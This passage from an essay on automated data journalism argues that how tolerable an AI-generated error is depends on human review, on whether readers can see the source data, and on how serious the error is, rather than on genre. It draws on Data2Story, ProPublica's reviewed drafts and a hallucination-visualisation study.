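The method also favours claims that code can reproduce. One human article used data on repair cafés, where volunteers mend household goods. Citing expert testimony, the reporter blamed manufacturers for making phones, cars and tractors that independent mechanics cannot diagnose or repair. Nothing in the table supported that claim. Data2Story could show that the cafés successfully repaired knives far more often than printers, but it did not explain why. Across all 18 pairs, its stories covered about half of the claims in the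 human articles.

### Is it the genre that makes an error tolerable?

Suppose a program writes that the Herons' crowds fell by 25%, when they fell by 15%. The same sentence could appear in three places:

| Where it appears | Who checks it first | What the reader can see |
|---|---|---|
| News report published automatically | nobody | usually only the text |
| Caption beside its chart | nobody | bars for 9,000 and 7,650 |
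| Analyst's draft story | the analyst | the whole dataset |

A simple model helps to compare them. If a reviewer catches the error with probability $r$, and a reader who receives it notices it with probability $v$, the chance that it misleads that reader is

$(1-r)(1-v)$

An error in the news report is unlikely to be caught before publication or noticed by a reader, so it misleads nearly everyone who reads the sentence. If, hypothetically, 60% of readers notice that the caption doesn't match the bars, the error misleads the other 40%. If the analyst finds 85% of errors, as one annotator did in basketball stories, and the published story doesn't show its data, an error misleads 15% of readers on average. These results don't depend on whether the text is called news, a caption or a data story.

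Tolerance for errors changes with whether someone reviews the text and whether the reader can see the mistake, even within the same genre, so genre itself doesn't explain it. A caption that misidentifies a medicine is a nuisance to someone who can read the label, but it is dangerous for a person who can't. ProPublica could accept faulty first drafts of its automated school profiles because editors read them, but publishing those drafts unreviewed would have caused a scandal.

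Data stories can change in the same way. Lin and colleagues present Data2Story as a collaborator for journalists, who would supply the editorial judgement, but the system runs without human feedback. They name two companies, CitizenPortal and Locunity, that already use AI agents to produce news articles at scale. If a publisher releases an agent's data story without reading it, the story has the same problem as any other automated news report.

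Showing readers a source protects them only if they use it. Of the 53 people who rated Data2Story, 66% found the Inspector's links helpful, but 25% found them distracting. Highlighting doubtful passages may work better. In *The Performance–Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026), readers took a quiz on texts that contained hallucinations. Their accuracy on questions about unsupported statements rose from 72% to 82% with the most informative markings, still below the 90% to 93% on questions about sound content.

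Besides review and visibility, the possible consequences of an error also affect how it is judged. A blind person who asks an app about a sculpture and then about a pill bottle would find both answers equally hard to check, but a mistake about the bottle could be far more serious. Reiter makes this distinction between critical and non-critical errors, and it applies within any genre.

Genre helps determine what counts as an error. "Higher prices drove fans away" is an error in a caption meant only to describe the chart, but it is ordinary reporting in a feature article if the writer has evidence for it from outside the table.
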